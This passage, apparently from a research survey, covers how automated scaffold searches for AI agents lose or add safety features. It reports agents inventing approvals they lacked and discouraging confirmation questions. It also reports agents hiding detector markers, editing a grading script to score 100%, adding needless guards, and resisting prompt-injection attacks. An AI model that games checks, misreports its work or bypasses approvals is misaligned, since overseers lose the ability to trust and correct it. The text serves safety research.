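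2. They ran both agents on each remaining test. For up to five rounds, an optimizer rewrote the prompt, looking for a version on which the self-revising agent failed and the unrevised agent stayed safe. A judge also had to trace the failure to an earlier revision.
3. They reported the results on the versions that came out of this process.

Das and colleagues' procedure looks for tests that the unrevised agent passes, so the agent's success on those tests is expected. They compare the procedure to red teaming, in which testers look for failures to prove that they exist, and warn that the discovered cases need not be representative. The 316 failures are therefore useful as evidence that such failures exist, but not as an estimate of how often self-revision makes an assistant unsafe.

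The fairer figures come from every version of every prompt that the procedure tried, including those it discarded. Across 3,435 attempts each, the self-revising agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and the unrevised ones 833 times (24.3%). From the published counts, the results break down like this:

| | Unrevised agent unsafe | Unrevised agent safe |
|---|---|---|
| Self-revising agent unsafe | 591 | 514 |
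| Self-revising agent safe | 242 | 2,088 |

More than half of the self-revising agents' failures came on prompts that the unrevised agents also failed. On another 242 prompts, only the unrevised agents failed. The self-revising agents' failure rate was therefore about eight points higher, or a third more failures, rather than 316 failures against zero.

Even this comparison is biased toward finding harm, because the optimizer was still trying to produce prompts that would make only the self-revising agent fail. Das and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻²³, but they calculated these by treating each version of a prompt as independent evidence, when up to six versions descend from the same test. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size on untuned requests is unknown.

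The wording of some published tests adds to the doubt. Several ask the agent to apply a "standing" preference or framework from its earlier tasks, which the unrevised agent never stored. In one, the user asks the agent to send a friend a casual note about being late for dinner and to include complete insurance member IDs and banking details. The self-revising agent had written itself a rule to always include such identifiers in benefits paperwork, and it included them in the note. The judge reasonably counted this as a privacy failure, but the user had asked for those details.

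The judging appears sound. The safety judge ran on Kimi K2.5, one of the models under test, but a GPT-5.6 Sol auditor agreed with most of its verdicts. The auditor confirmed 93.6% of the failures the judge reported, and the judge caught 96.7% of what the auditor counted as failures. On 70 judgments that people checked, the judge missed no failures and raised two false alarms.

### Guardrails that a new rule overrides

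Das and colleagues sort the failures into four types. The closest to losing a safety feature is what they call guardrail erosion, in which an update weakens the authorization, confirmation or safety conditions under which the agent will act. The self-revising agents failed 45.0% of the tests for guardrail erosion, about the same rate as for the other types.

In one case, Kimi K2.5's initial instructions told it to seek the user's approval, but it wrote a line into its operating instructions telling it to assume the standard delegation thresholds and note the source of authority when a task needs approval. Later, the user asked for an email telling a vendor coordinator that a record was still awaiting follow-up. Instead of seeking approval, the agent in effect claimed to have it, drafting a packet that described internal approvals as complete and the finance and legal queues as cleared, and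 that claimed authority for expedited routing.

Failures from revised rules often followed this pattern, with a new rule containing words like "always" or "all future" taking priority over the safety text at the top of the instructions. As with GEPA's note template, a text comparison of only the original safety rules could miss the problem.

Another agent, running on Grok 4.3, wrote a tool for recovering a task after its context had overflowed. The tool's description included instructions not to ask the user to repeat the request, but to reconstruct it from whatever evidence was available. The agent had previously been free to ask a clarifying question, a basic form of confirmation, and these instructions discouraged it from doing so. In a third case, the agent listed explicit limits on a colleague's authority, but in the same answer produced a template that let her close out a vendor contract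 beyond those limits.

The agents' reasoning gives some sign of how this happens. Das and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol annotate 480 reasoning traces from Kimi K2.5 without showing it the final answers or outcomes. In 20.8% of traces from unrevised agents and 39.2% from self-revising agents, the agent set aside a safety boundary it had identified earlier. The difference was much smaller for Luna, 11.3% against 16.2%, but only summaries of its reasoning were available. The traces come from the same selected tests, so they probably exaggerate the difference too.

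Agents that could revise their tools failed the most safety tests, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for those that revised their rules and 37.1% for those that revised their memory handling. A tool built for one task still runs in the next, even if it is unsuitable there, and the model's reasoning may look harmless while the code does something unsafe. In a different set-up, Shao and colleagues found that agents built and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in more than 76% of cases.

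The clearest example is a tool that Luna wrote for coordinating a hiking trip. The tool can hide booking references, but only if the caller turns on an option. In the test, the user pushed the agent toward disclosure by asking for the full packet with every booking reference. The agent redacted the version meant for the hiking club but also included an internal version with the references in full, which the judge counted as the failure. Das and colleagues class this failure under privacy and misplaced context, not guardrail erosion.

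## What published searches removed, kept and added

Some papers on design search include the scaffolds or code changes their systems produced, so readers can see which features were removed and which were added. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents edit their own code, one of these published changes removed part of a log.

### A log that the score depended on

Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop the agent's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from making up tool use. When its context was very long, the model tended to write a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In their printed example, its output showed six tests passing when it hadn't run any.

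To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the scaffold add special markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a call. Each agent ran on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned up to one point for having no imitated calls and, if it had none, up to one more for using a tool in every call to the model.

The search ran for 150 iterations. One agent reached an average score of 1.67 out of 2. Its ancestors had first improved the tool logs to make invented calls easier to detect, and the search then tried fixes such as deleting invented tool use from the model's text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications without solving the problem. It had stopped writing the markers the detector looked for, although its instructions told it not to change them.

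The code change looks harmless. It replaces the markers for a tool's name, input and result with one structured record of all three, and a comment describes this as a format change. A person reading the log could still see every real tool call.

Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, meaning that the agent improved the measurement without fixing the problem. That seems right, and it makes the case weaker evidence for the claim about unscored safety features, because the score here was meant to count the harm, using the log. Removing the markers raised the score by disabling the detector. A search that counts only solved tasks would not have that reason to remove the markers.

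The case shows that a written instruction may not protect a log, and that any score is at risk if it relies on records written by code the search can edit. The researchers hid the detector's code from the agents. They found that objective hacking was more frequent when the code was visible, but they give no rates. It is also unclear whether the agent meant to defeat the detector. It may have been tidying the log, and the search would have rewarded the change either way.

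### Defensive code lost in ordinary revisions

Ordinary programs can also lose safeguards when a model revises them repeatedly. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, had models revise each of 24 small Python and Java programs ten times in a row. (The "scaffold" in the title is part of the name of their tool, which protects ordinary code.) Each program came with tests and defensive code, such as validation of user input. Some requests were for new features, more speed or better security, and others were deliberately vague.

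With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the 96 sequences ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with, according to Semgrep, a scanner that looks for known risky patterns. The figure was 28.6% even when the requests asked for better security.

A scanner of this kind can miss a deleted check if the remaining code doesn't match a risky pattern. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, review the programs for security flaws that the scanner would miss. They then compared several rules for accepting a revision, with GPT-5-Nano writing the code:

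| Rule for accepting a revision | Sequences with more serious flaws found by the scanner | Sequences with more hidden flaws found by the reviewer | Lines added or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Scanner finds nothing new | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| All tests pass | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Both of these | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Chen and colleagues' full system | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

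The rule that requires only passing tests is the closest to a gate that counts solved tasks, and it had the most hidden flaws. But the percentages suggest 96 sequences per rule, which would mean 22 sequences had hidden flaws under this rule and 12 did with no rule. Even if the sequences were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.06, and they aren't independent because they share 24 programs. The data are better evidence that tests and scans failed to prevent the losses than that they made them worse.

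Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a passed scan as proof of safety and attempt larger rewrites. Their data don't support this, since the total number of changed lines was almost the same with and without the scanner.

They describe three typical losses. When asked to simplify a program, the model deleted a function that validated user input. The scanner found nothing wrong because the database queries were still in a safe form. When asked to make a program faster, the model replaced specific error handling with an empty block that discards errors, which is similar to losing a log. When asked for an administrator shortcut, it added a route around the permission checks, although the user had more or less requested the bypass.

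No search scored these revisions, so the study is evidence about proposers, not selection. Models that revise code for some other purpose sometimes drop its defenses, and passing tests doesn't reveal the loss. The study covers only programs of at most 392 lines, and its findings of hidden flaws rest on one model's judgments.

Chen and colleagues' own system lists the security-critical parts of a program, such as validation functions and permission checks, and rejects revisions that remove the important ones. It also runs the tests and the scanner, limits the size of each change, and tells the model why earlier attempts failed. With these safeguards, the system completed 77% of the requested changes, compared with 100% when it accepted every revision.

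### Checks that help the agent finish

Searches also add checks when the checks raise the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. One descendant, which solved 40.5% of its tasks, had a tool that replaces a passage only if that exact passage appears once in the file. Many later agents were built on that one. Another descendant's tool canceled an edit if the surrounding code had changed too much, but that agent solved only 23.3%. The two tools differed in other ways, so the difference in scores does not measure the value of either check. Both checks prevent accidental damage to a file, which would often make the agent fail the task.

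Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, alternate between searching for a better scaffold and training the model that runs in it. They started from mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop in which the model issues shell commands. In the version where Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the changes, the search added four checks:

| Added check | Failure it addresses |
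|---|---|
| Warn the agent near the step or time limit and ask for its best attempt | The run ends with nothing submitted |
| Send back an empty submission once | The agent forgot to include new files |
| Hold the next submission once and ask the agent to compare function names with the code and tests | The fix relies on a guessed interface |
| If the submitted patch can't be applied, submit the changes recorded in the sandbox | The patch is malformed |

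The whole procedure raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 61.0% to 71.6%, but that includes the gain from training. In another version, where the model proposed its own scaffold changes, the final scaffold alone added 3.5 points for the untrained model.

Requiring the agent to check its work before a submission goes through resembles a confirmation step, but no person is involved. The extra turn also uses little of the agent's 250-step budget. The warning near the limit is less clearly a safety improvement. On the benchmark, submitting nothing always fails, so a guess can only help, but a developer may prefer an agent that admits it ran out of time to one that submits a half-finished fix.

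This search could not remove anything. The proposer was instructed to keep all of the parent scaffold's methods word for word and add exactly one new mechanism, and an automatic check enforced this. The case is therefore good evidence of what a search adds to raise its score, but no evidence of whether a search would keep a safety feature it could delete.

### Fewer steps and fewer violations together

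A shorter run can be as careful as a longer one. *StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) evolved scaffolds for business software, using GPT-5.4 as both the agent and the proposer. One of its benchmarks, AutomationBench, has 100 finance workflows across 47 simulated applications. An agent that violates a guardrail during a task scores zero for that task.

| AutomationBench, 100 tasks | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
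|---|---|---|
| Score | 57.1% | 83.2% |
| Turns per task | 16.35 | 11.98 |
| Cost per task | $0.14 | $0.10 |
| Tasks with a guardrail violation | 20 | 4 |
| Guardrail violations in total | 33 | 4 |

The search accepted five changes for this benchmark. They include instructions to sort through the work before changing any data and to take the date from the simulated clock. They also include calculators for dates and finance, and tools that edit spreadsheet rows in a structured way instead of changing raw cells. These could plausibly both save turns and prevent violations, because an agent that gets the date or the sum right has less to repair. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of individual changes.

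The benchmark counted the violations, as the privacy score in PUPA did, so the result is consistent with the selection argument. It also shows that a search can shorten an agent's runs without cutting its safeguards.

The violation counts include tasks that the search used, so they may look slightly better than they would on new tasks alone. But overfitting probably doesn't explain much of the improvement, since the score rose more on held-out tasks (29.3 points) than on the tasks used in the search (23.0 points).

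On EnterpriseOps-Gym, another of the paper's benchmarks, the evolved scaffold cut the average run from 18.1 turns to 9.9 and raised task success from 23.3% to 43.7%. The paper does not report the number of guardrail violations on this benchmark, so it is unclear whether the shorter runs were safer, less safe or equally safe. Its list of forbidden edits covers only ways of cheating on the benchmark, such as hard-coding answers, and does not include removing a safeguard.

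### Guards against failures that never happened

Proposers sometimes add a guard when there is nothing to guard against. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a toy board game. The proposer received records of past games, with every move labeled legal or illegal, and could switch on any of four scaffold components. One repaired badly written moves, one blocked moves off the board, one blocked "special-rule violations," and one only added notes. The only special-rule violation was an illegal castling move, which appeared only if the researchers inserted it by hand.

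A simple program checked every record, so there was no doubt about whether a failure had occurred. Five models each acted as the proposer, for 60 runs in most conditions:

| Games shown to the proposer | Runs that switched on the special-rule guard |
|---|---|
| Some contain the illegal castling move | 60 of 60 |
| All legal, with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| All legal, but moves to the same square happen to repeat | 15 of 60 |
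| The same games, with a note that the rules are complete | 0 of 60 |
| The same games, with instructions that don't presuppose failures | 0 of 60 |
| All legal, with patterns that resemble no familiar game rule | 0 of 180 |

When the models added the unneeded guard, their explanation was typically that the repeated moves probably broke a special rule. Some board games restrict repetition, but this one doesn't. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two of the five models never added the guard, so the overall rate of 25% isn't a good estimate for any particular proposer.

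Wang and colleagues then ran loops of four rounds that could add guards but never remove them. When the gate accepted any change that didn't lower the score, 11 of 60 scaffolds ended up with the unneeded guard. When the gate required an improvement, 2 of 60 had it, because the guard came in the same edit as real fixes. A gate that credited a guard only for stopping a confirmed failure never admitted the unneeded guard, and it still adopted the real fixes in all 60 loops.

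The unneeded guard has no effect on the score because it blocks no legal move and prevents no failure. A confirmation step or a log can also have no effect if none of the search tasks contains a trap, and a gate that credits only confirmed failures would keep both out.

In another test, Wang and colleagues gave the proposer a list of what each component had achieved. The proposer removed the useless guard when the list was accurate, but it removed useful fixes just as readily when they falsified the list. This suggests that a proposer given an accurate list of solved tasks or prevented failures might cut a safety log, because the list would show no achievements for the log. Nobody has tested this with an actual safety log.

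The toy game also limits how far these rates apply. Its guards enforce game rules and don't protect anyone from harm, and the proposer picks from a short menu instead of writing code. Wang and colleagues also tried a security version, which seemed to show unnecessary fixes in up to 98% of cases, but the effect disappeared once they corrected flaws in the design.

### What tends to stay and what tends to go

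Searches mostly add features that run without a person and handle failures that occur in the search tasks. Examples are the edit tool that refuses ambiguous changes, the check for empty submissions and the finance calculators. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its logs when better logs helped it with the problem it was scored on. None of the searches in this section added a step in which the agent asks a person for approval.

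Searches have weakened or removed features such as the markers in the tool log and, in So and colleagues' loops, identity checks that the agent repeated at every login. The markers interfered with a high score, and the repeated checks used up steps. GEPA left the credential rules alone but caused trouble by adding an instruction beside them. Chen and colleagues' programs lost input validation and error handling, but only because the model was carrying out requests for other changes.

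These reports can't show how often searches remove safety features, because few of the searches had any to remove. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Wei and colleagues' search both started from bare agents. If a scaffold starts without a confirmation step, the lack of one at the end doesn't mean the search removed it.

Published examples are also a selected sample. Researchers who want a better coding agent usually publish the winning scaffold and discuss the changes that helped, and they have little reason to check whether the search removed a log. Zhang and colleagues noticed the missing markers in an experiment that was specifically about those markers. Safety researchers look for failures and publish the ones they find. Unnoticed removals make the problem seem rarer than it is, while the search for failures makes it seem more common, and we can't tell from the papers which effect is larger.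 Companies that run such searches on their own products may publish nothing.

Zhang and colleagues promised to release every agent in their archive along with the code changes that produced it. Someone could then count how many of the 150 iterations in the hallucination experiment interfered with the markers, instead of relying on one printed example. They couldn't use the archive to measure how often the search removed confirmation steps, because the first agent didn't have any.

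## Putting safety into the score

If a search loses safety features because their benefit earns no points, the direct remedy is to award points for that benefit. Two benchmarks already do this. PUPA's score includes privacy, AutomationBench gives zero to any task with a guardrail violation, and the searches that ran on them improved on both counts. Most proposals, though, score each scaffold separately on solved tasks and safety, so they need a rule for choosing between two scaffolds when one scores higher on tasks and the other on safety.

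### Four rules for two scores

Let F be the share of tasks an agent solves and S its safety score. A weighted sum, αF + (1 − α)S, combines the two into one number. The weight α sets how much F must rise to offset a given loss in S, so an agent with a lower S can still get a higher total if it solves enough additional tasks.

With a hard threshold, the search maximizes one score while requiring a minimum on the other. With alternation, it accepts changes based on task success in one generation and on safety in the next.

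The Tchebycheff rule, which Yu and colleagues use in Harmony Harness, looks at how far a scaffold H falls short of the best values found so far. If z_F and z_S are those best values and λ_F and λ_S are weights that add up to 1, the rule computes

g(H) = max( λ_F (z_F − F), λ_S (z_S − S) )

and prefers the scaffold with the lower g. Only the larger of the two weighted shortfalls counts. The search runs several pairs of weights side by side and keeps one scaffold for each. A child replaces the current scaffold for a pair of weights if its g is lower, and it can replace at most two scaffolds. At the end, Yu and colleagues pick the scaffold whose worse score is highest.

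Suppose scaffold A solves 80% of tasks with a safety score of 62, and scaffold B solves 70% with a safety score of 70. The best values so far are 80% for tasks solved and 90 for safety.

| Rule | A | B | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights (higher is better) | 71 | 70 | A |
| Safety of at least 60, then most tasks solved | passes, 80 | passes, 70 | A |
| Alternation, task-success generation | 80 | 70 | A |
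| Alternation, safety generation | 62 | 70 | B |
| Tchebycheff, equal weights (lower is better) | 14 | 10 | B |
| Tchebycheff, weights 0.75 on tasks and 0.25 on safety | 7 | 7.5 | A |

The weighted sum ranks A higher because A scores ten points more than B on tasks and only eight less on safety. The equal-weight Tchebycheff rule ranks B higher because A is 28 points short of the ideal on safety, and a perfect task score can't compensate for that.

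Choosing by weighted sum can also rule out good compromises. If three scaffolds score (80, 40), (40, 80) and (58, 58), one of the lopsided scaffolds has a sum of at least 60 for any weights that add up to 1, so the balanced scaffold never wins. The equal-weight Tchebycheff rule would choose the balanced one.

The trade-off between task success and safety depends on how the safety score S is defined as well as on the weights. Suppose removing a confirmation step raises task success by ten points, one task in ten contains a trap, and without the step the agent causes harm in half of the traps. If S is the share of all tasks without harm, it falls by five points, but an equal-weight average of success and S still rises by 2.5, so the search deletes the step. If S covers only the trap tasks, it falls by 50 points, the average falls by 20, and the step stays. Either definition would look reasonable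 in a paper. Counting harmful runs also treats a lost cache entry and a lost customer database as equally bad unless they are weighted differently.

### How the rules compared

Yu and colleagues tested these rules on the 30 SecRepoBench search tasks, using code security as the safety score. The figures are averages over three runs, and each task counts for 3.3 points.

| Rule for accepting changes | Code works | Code is secure | Both |
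|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Security only | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| Hard threshold | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Weighted sum (three weightings) | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Alternation | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Harmony Harness (Tchebycheff) | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

Rewarding security alone made about three more programs secure but did not increase the number that were both secure and working. When a prompt evolved for functionality was merged with one evolved for safety, only 50.0% of programs were both. Combining two separately evolved scaffolds gave 53.3%, which was lower than the result of the search that had ignored security.

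The Tchebycheff rule deserves only part of the credit for the last row. Harmony Harness has two other components. One stores general changes separately from changes that suit a single benchmark, and the other has a planner that chooses the steps for each task. Yu and colleagues added the components one at a time:

| Version | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Tchebycheff rule alone | 76.7% | 63.3% |
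| With general and benchmark-specific changes kept apart | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| With the planner as well | 93.3% | 76.7% |

The two-score search by itself accounted for about 20 of the 37 points gained in security and about 17 of the 30 points gained on both measures.

Yu and colleagues ran the weighted sum, the threshold and alternation with the extra components switched on. With those components on in both cases, changing the weighted sum to the Tchebycheff rule added 20 points of security but only 6.7 points, or two tasks, on both measures together. The Tchebycheff rule without the components scored lower on both measures together than the weighted sum with them (63.3% against 70.0%). Yu and colleagues write that their margin does not come from the rule alone. They report no weighted sum without the extra components, so their results don't show how the rules differ on their own.

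The comparison also gives little evidence about safety features that greatly reduce task success, because working code and secure code mostly went together on these tasks. In a run with the Tchebycheff rule alone, the first two generations produced a balanced scaffold (70.0% on each score) and one that was more secure but solved fewer tasks (76.7% on security and 56.7% on task success). By the third generation, one scaffold matched the best value on both scores, so no trade-off remained. Yu and colleagues name settings where the two goals conflict as the most important next step. The clean-up agent with three steps is one such setting.

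### What happens above a threshold

The hard threshold left security at 60.0%, one task above the starting scaffold and the same as the search that ignored security. A threshold rejects any scaffold below the minimum and treats all others as equally safe, so the search chooses among those that pass using only the other score.

That may be fine if the aim is only to keep the safety a scaffold already has. *SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt optimizer at LinkedIn with this kind of floor. The optimizer rewrites prompts for models that grade other systems' output, and a developer can name a second metric that no rewrite may push below a minimum. One of the paper's 13 grading tasks used the floor, with precision as the second metric and a minimum of about 0.80 taken from the starting prompt. The mechanism would be the same for a safety metric.

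A minimum safety score works only if it is close to the scaffold's starting score. If a scaffold starts at 95 and the minimum is 80, the search can lower safety by up to 15 points. Based on the selection argument, it will probably do so when that raises the other score.

*Evolution Under Fire* puts the floor on usefulness instead. A scaffold can become a parent only if it stays about as useful as the starting scaffold, and the search then looks for scaffolds that resist injected instructions. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the share of successful attacks fell from 50.4% to 3.0%, and the agent completed 28 of 60 ordinary tasks, up from 27. The floor matters because the safest agent on such a benchmark is often useless. CaMeL, a published defense tested for comparison, stopped all 560 attacks but completed none of the 60 tasks.

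On Agent-SafetyBench, which covers a wider range of risky behavior, the same approach reduced unsafe outcomes from 82.6% to 62.0% of cases, but it also lowered the helpfulness score from 54.8% to 48.3%.

Another option is to leave the trade-off open until the search is over. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOAE* that a fixed weighted sum makes the search discard candidates that would suit a different deployment. Their method keeps the whole Pareto frontier, as Meta-Harness does. It works on a smaller scale than scaffold search, tuning a short set of instructions for planning, tool use and stopping separately for each user request. It does seven complete runs per request and scores them for task performance, quality of the steps taken, and safety.

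Jiang and colleagues' method applies a preference only after that. It drops any run that did worse than the first on task performance or safety, then returns the best remaining run, or the first run if no other qualifies. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips under budgets and other constraints, the method improved all three scores for each of three models.

Applied to scaffolds, this would let the developer make a choice that a greedy gate makes automatically. If deleting a confirmation step raises task success and lowers safety, the parent and the child both survive, and someone can compare them and decide. It wouldn't help when the deletion is masked, because the child then solves more tasks with the same safety score, and the parent drops out.

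### When the search fits the safety measure

A search can raise a safety score without making the agent safer. Yu and colleagues measured how much of each search's security gain remained on the shifted tasks. The table shows the change in security from the starting scaffold, in points.

| Search | SecRepoBench, search tasks | SecRepoBench, shifted | BaxBench, search tasks | BaxBench, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
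| Meta-Harness, security only | +13.3 | +3.3 | +17.9 | +3.6 |
| Meta-Harness, both scores | +16.6 | +3.3 | +14.3 | +3.6 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, one combined reward | +20.0 | 0.0 | +10.7 | +3.6 |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +20.0 | +21.4 | +10.7 |

The Meta-Harness and Darwin Gödel Machine searches kept at most about one extra secure task on each set of shifted tasks, while Harmony Harness kept about half of its gain. Many of these differences are only a single task, so the ranking among the weaker searches means little. Still, every search lost at least 45% of what it had gained.

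The edits from the Darwin Gödel Machine runs help explain the loss. One child treated every task as a read past the end of a buffer, reached through the UTF-8 decoding code, and directed every repair there. Another had a list of fixes based on the assumption that the bug was always a write past the end. These assumptions were right often enough on the search tasks for the search to keep both children.

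Some of Harmony Harness's gain seems to be a general improvement. Yu and colleagues took the scaffold evolved on BaxBench and ran it unchanged on CWEval, a set of 357 short programming problems in five languages. With it, 89.4% of solutions were secure, compared with 73.9% for the same model in an ordinary coding scaffold, but the share that worked was two points lower. Security rose by about 14 points in both C and C++, which were not among BaxBench's languages.

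The most extreme case is a variant that reached 100% on all three measures on the 30 SecRepoBench search tasks. The proposer could read the grader's raw error messages, and the loop accepted any child that solved at least as many tasks as before. Yu and colleagues inspected the winner's runs and found that the code was not secure. They conclude that the scaffold satisfied the measurement without having the property the measurement was supposed to capture.

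Yu and colleagues attribute the result to the acceptance rule, but the variant also changed what the proposer could read, so either change could be responsible. Their account also doesn't explain how insecure code got past every exploit. The result is still a good reason to distrust even a perfect safety score on search tasks, and therefore their own 93.3%, which they say is not evidence by itself. They rely on the held-out results, where the scaffold produced working, secure code on 86.7% of similar tasks and 66.7% of shifted ones.

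That failure occurred even though the variant ran in an isolated container with no network access and the system restored the grading files after every edit. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues removed those protections. The agent edited the grading script, and the run reported 100% on everything.

### Searching against an adversary

If the score uses a fixed set of attacks, the search can produce a scaffold that stops only those attacks. Some systems therefore have a second model look for new attacks as the scaffold changes.

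In *Evolution Under Fire*, the second search starts once the first has produced scaffolds that are both useful and resistant to attack. It rewrites the injected text and keeps a new attack only if it succeeds and the agent still finishes the user's task. Of 82 such attacks found on AgentDyn, 43 also succeeded against all four of the other scaffolds tested. Another round of scaffold search then adds the new attacks to its measures.

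A comparison search had the same starting point and budget but no new attacks. The two searches produced nearly the same number of sufficiently useful scaffolds, 37 and 38, but the one with new attacks found many more with very low attack success.

*MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) assumes a stronger attacker that can take over an agent in a team and rewrite its instructions. It treats the design as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. A designer model, GPT-5.1, proposes a system of agents, tools and communication links. An attacker model, Qwen3 32B, then tries 25 ways of taking over one agent. The designer receives the five most damaging attacks and revises the system.

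MaMa's search maximizes the weighted sum q + ηs, where q is the quality of the output with no attack and s is safety under the strongest attacks. The weight η is 1, so quality and safety count equally. Judge models rate both from one to five, and their ratings agreed well with human ratings of 50 runs. MaMa builds on AFlow, the search that Shao and colleagues tested.

The initial systems already had two common safeguards, a tool filter and limits on which tools each agent can use. The table shows how the initial and evolved systems performed.

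| Environment | Safety rating under attack: initial → evolved | Success of attacks with a set goal: initial → evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 1.66 → 3.81 | 56% → 17% |
| Personal assistant | 1.53 → 3.75 | 39% → 15% |
| Financial articles | 2.46 → 4.26 | 9% → 5% |
| Code generation | 3.20 → 4.63 | 47% → 25% |

The last column is the better evidence because the search did not use those attacks, and fixed rules instead of a judge model decided whether they succeeded. The evolved systems' safety gains were therefore not just a result of exploiting the judge model. The systems also resisted most instructions hidden in tool results, although in code generation a simple prompt that marks tool output as data did slightly better (7.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 9.7% for the evolved systems). Their output quality was close to that of systems from a search that optimized quality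 alone.

The features that MaMa added are closer to confirmation steps than anything in the searches scored only on tasks. In many of the evolved systems, one agent orders an action, a second drafts it and a third has to approve it. The approver is a model, not a person. The attacker can take over any single agent, so one approver isn't enough protection. A safeguard that backs up another therefore raises the score, which it normally wouldn't, and this probably explains why the search built in several agents that check each other.

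When Nöther and colleagues let the attacker control three agents during the search instead of one, the quality rating of the systems' work fell in all four environments, including from 3.4 to 1.5 for the personal assistant. They say the stronger attacker led to safer systems, but safety ratings rose steadily only for travel planning, and for code generation they fell from 4.6 to 4.0.

Safety features that a system generates for itself can create new problems. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, in which models write small programs that check whether an agent's planned actions are safe. EVOLVE stores these guardrail tools, merges them with new ones and reuses them. On three benchmarks, it identified unsafe behavior better than four other defenses.

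But when Yang and colleagues had a model check the tools for ten common kinds of security weakness, an average of more than 20% of those newly written with DeepSeek and GPT-4o were vulnerable. Among GPT-4o's tools for smart-home and other connected devices, 50% were. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models concentrate on making the check work and neglect the robustness of its code. This fits the selection argument, because a score for catching unsafe actions doesn't measure the safety of the tool that catches them.

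EVOLVE includes a separate auditor that inspects each tool before reuse. With the auditor, the share of vulnerable tools fell from 44.8% to 8.2% for DeepSeek's programming tools, and from 15.9% to 1.9% for GPT-4o's finance tools. A model judged which tools were vulnerable, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

### Which safety features can earn points

Permission checks are the easiest of the four kinds of safety feature to score, because a program can usually detect whether an attack reached a forbidden action. The benchmark needs attacks, ideally new ones, and enough ordinary tasks that blocking everything loses points.

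A benchmark can also score refusal handling if it includes requests that the agent should refuse, as *AgentAbstain* and Dai and Wang's tasks do. But a search could produce an agent that refuses the benchmark's harmful requests without being more careful about others.

A confirmation step can earn points for preventing harm only if the benchmark includes a simulated user who sometimes says no. ST-WebAgentBench's simulated user approves everything, so asking satisfies a written rule but never prevents an accident. A score that rewards asking would favor an agent that asks about everything, and users would soon learn to approve its requests without reading them. Rewarding the harm avoided is better, but every batch of tasks must then include many traps.

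Even a good measure of harm undervalues backup safeguards, so scaffolds could pass the large audits by So and colleagues and still lose safety margin. MaMa avoids this problem by making one component fail on purpose in every attack. This works for agents in a team but would be harder to do with a sentence in a prompt.

A log is the hardest safety feature to score because it helps only after something has gone wrong, and a benchmark run normally ends before then. To reward logging, a benchmark would have to continue the run until the log could be used. Some of MaMa's systems detect that a compromised agent has sent spam and then send an apology. They can get credit for this because the judge sees the whole episode.

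A benchmark could score a log in the same way by planting incidents and giving an investigator, either a person or another model, only the log. The score would be the share of incidents the investigator reconstructs correctly. None of these searches does this. The benchmark would also need an independent record of what the agent did to check the investigator's answers against. Otherwise the search could raise the score by altering the log, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's search did.

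## Protecting safety features from the search

A developer can also leave the score unchanged and restrict the search, either by putting safety features where the proposer can't edit them or by making the acceptance gate harder to pass. These remedies differ in how much they reduce task success and in whether they preserve safety features that nobody thought to protect.

### Out of the proposer's reach

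Many search systems already keep some code away from the proposer, usually to prevent cheating. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an allowlist that lets the proposer edit only the source files that implement the scaffold's functions, and bars it from evaluation code and benchmark data. In the files it may edit, the proposer can revise prompt rules, change tools and alter the agent's main loop. A permission check or confirmation step would normally be in the same files, so the allowlist protects the grader but not the safeguards.

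An allowlist can be as simple as a restriction on file paths. *SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses a coding agent to improve skill files, which are written instructions for a type of task. Lifting the path restriction let the same loop optimize the whole scaffold. The small model GPT-5.4-nano then scored 77.6% on a spreadsheet benchmark, while the much larger GPT-5.5 scored 76.2% with a standard scaffold and optimized skills. This gives developers a reason to lift such restrictions, but doing so lets the agent edit every check in the scaffold's code. The loop tests each version on separate validation tasks, but those tasks use the same score.

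The proposer has even more freedom in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026). The same model solves a batch of tasks and then edits the scaffold it runs on, which starts as a single 49-line file. The model can change everything except a fixed execution interface that calls the model, executes its commands and records the entire run.

A new version must pass a few engineering checks. It may change only the scaffold, must change something besides the proposer's notes, must stay within a limit on new lines, and must complete one task with a mock model. None of these checks tests for safety or compares scores. Deleted lines don't count toward the limit, so the proposer could cut a safety rule without using any of it.

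Xu warns that an agent in this position may remove safety restrictions written into its scaffold, and recommends keeping safeguards outside the scaffold and reviewing the evolved code before use. The experiments don't test this warning, because the starting file had no safety restrictions to remove.

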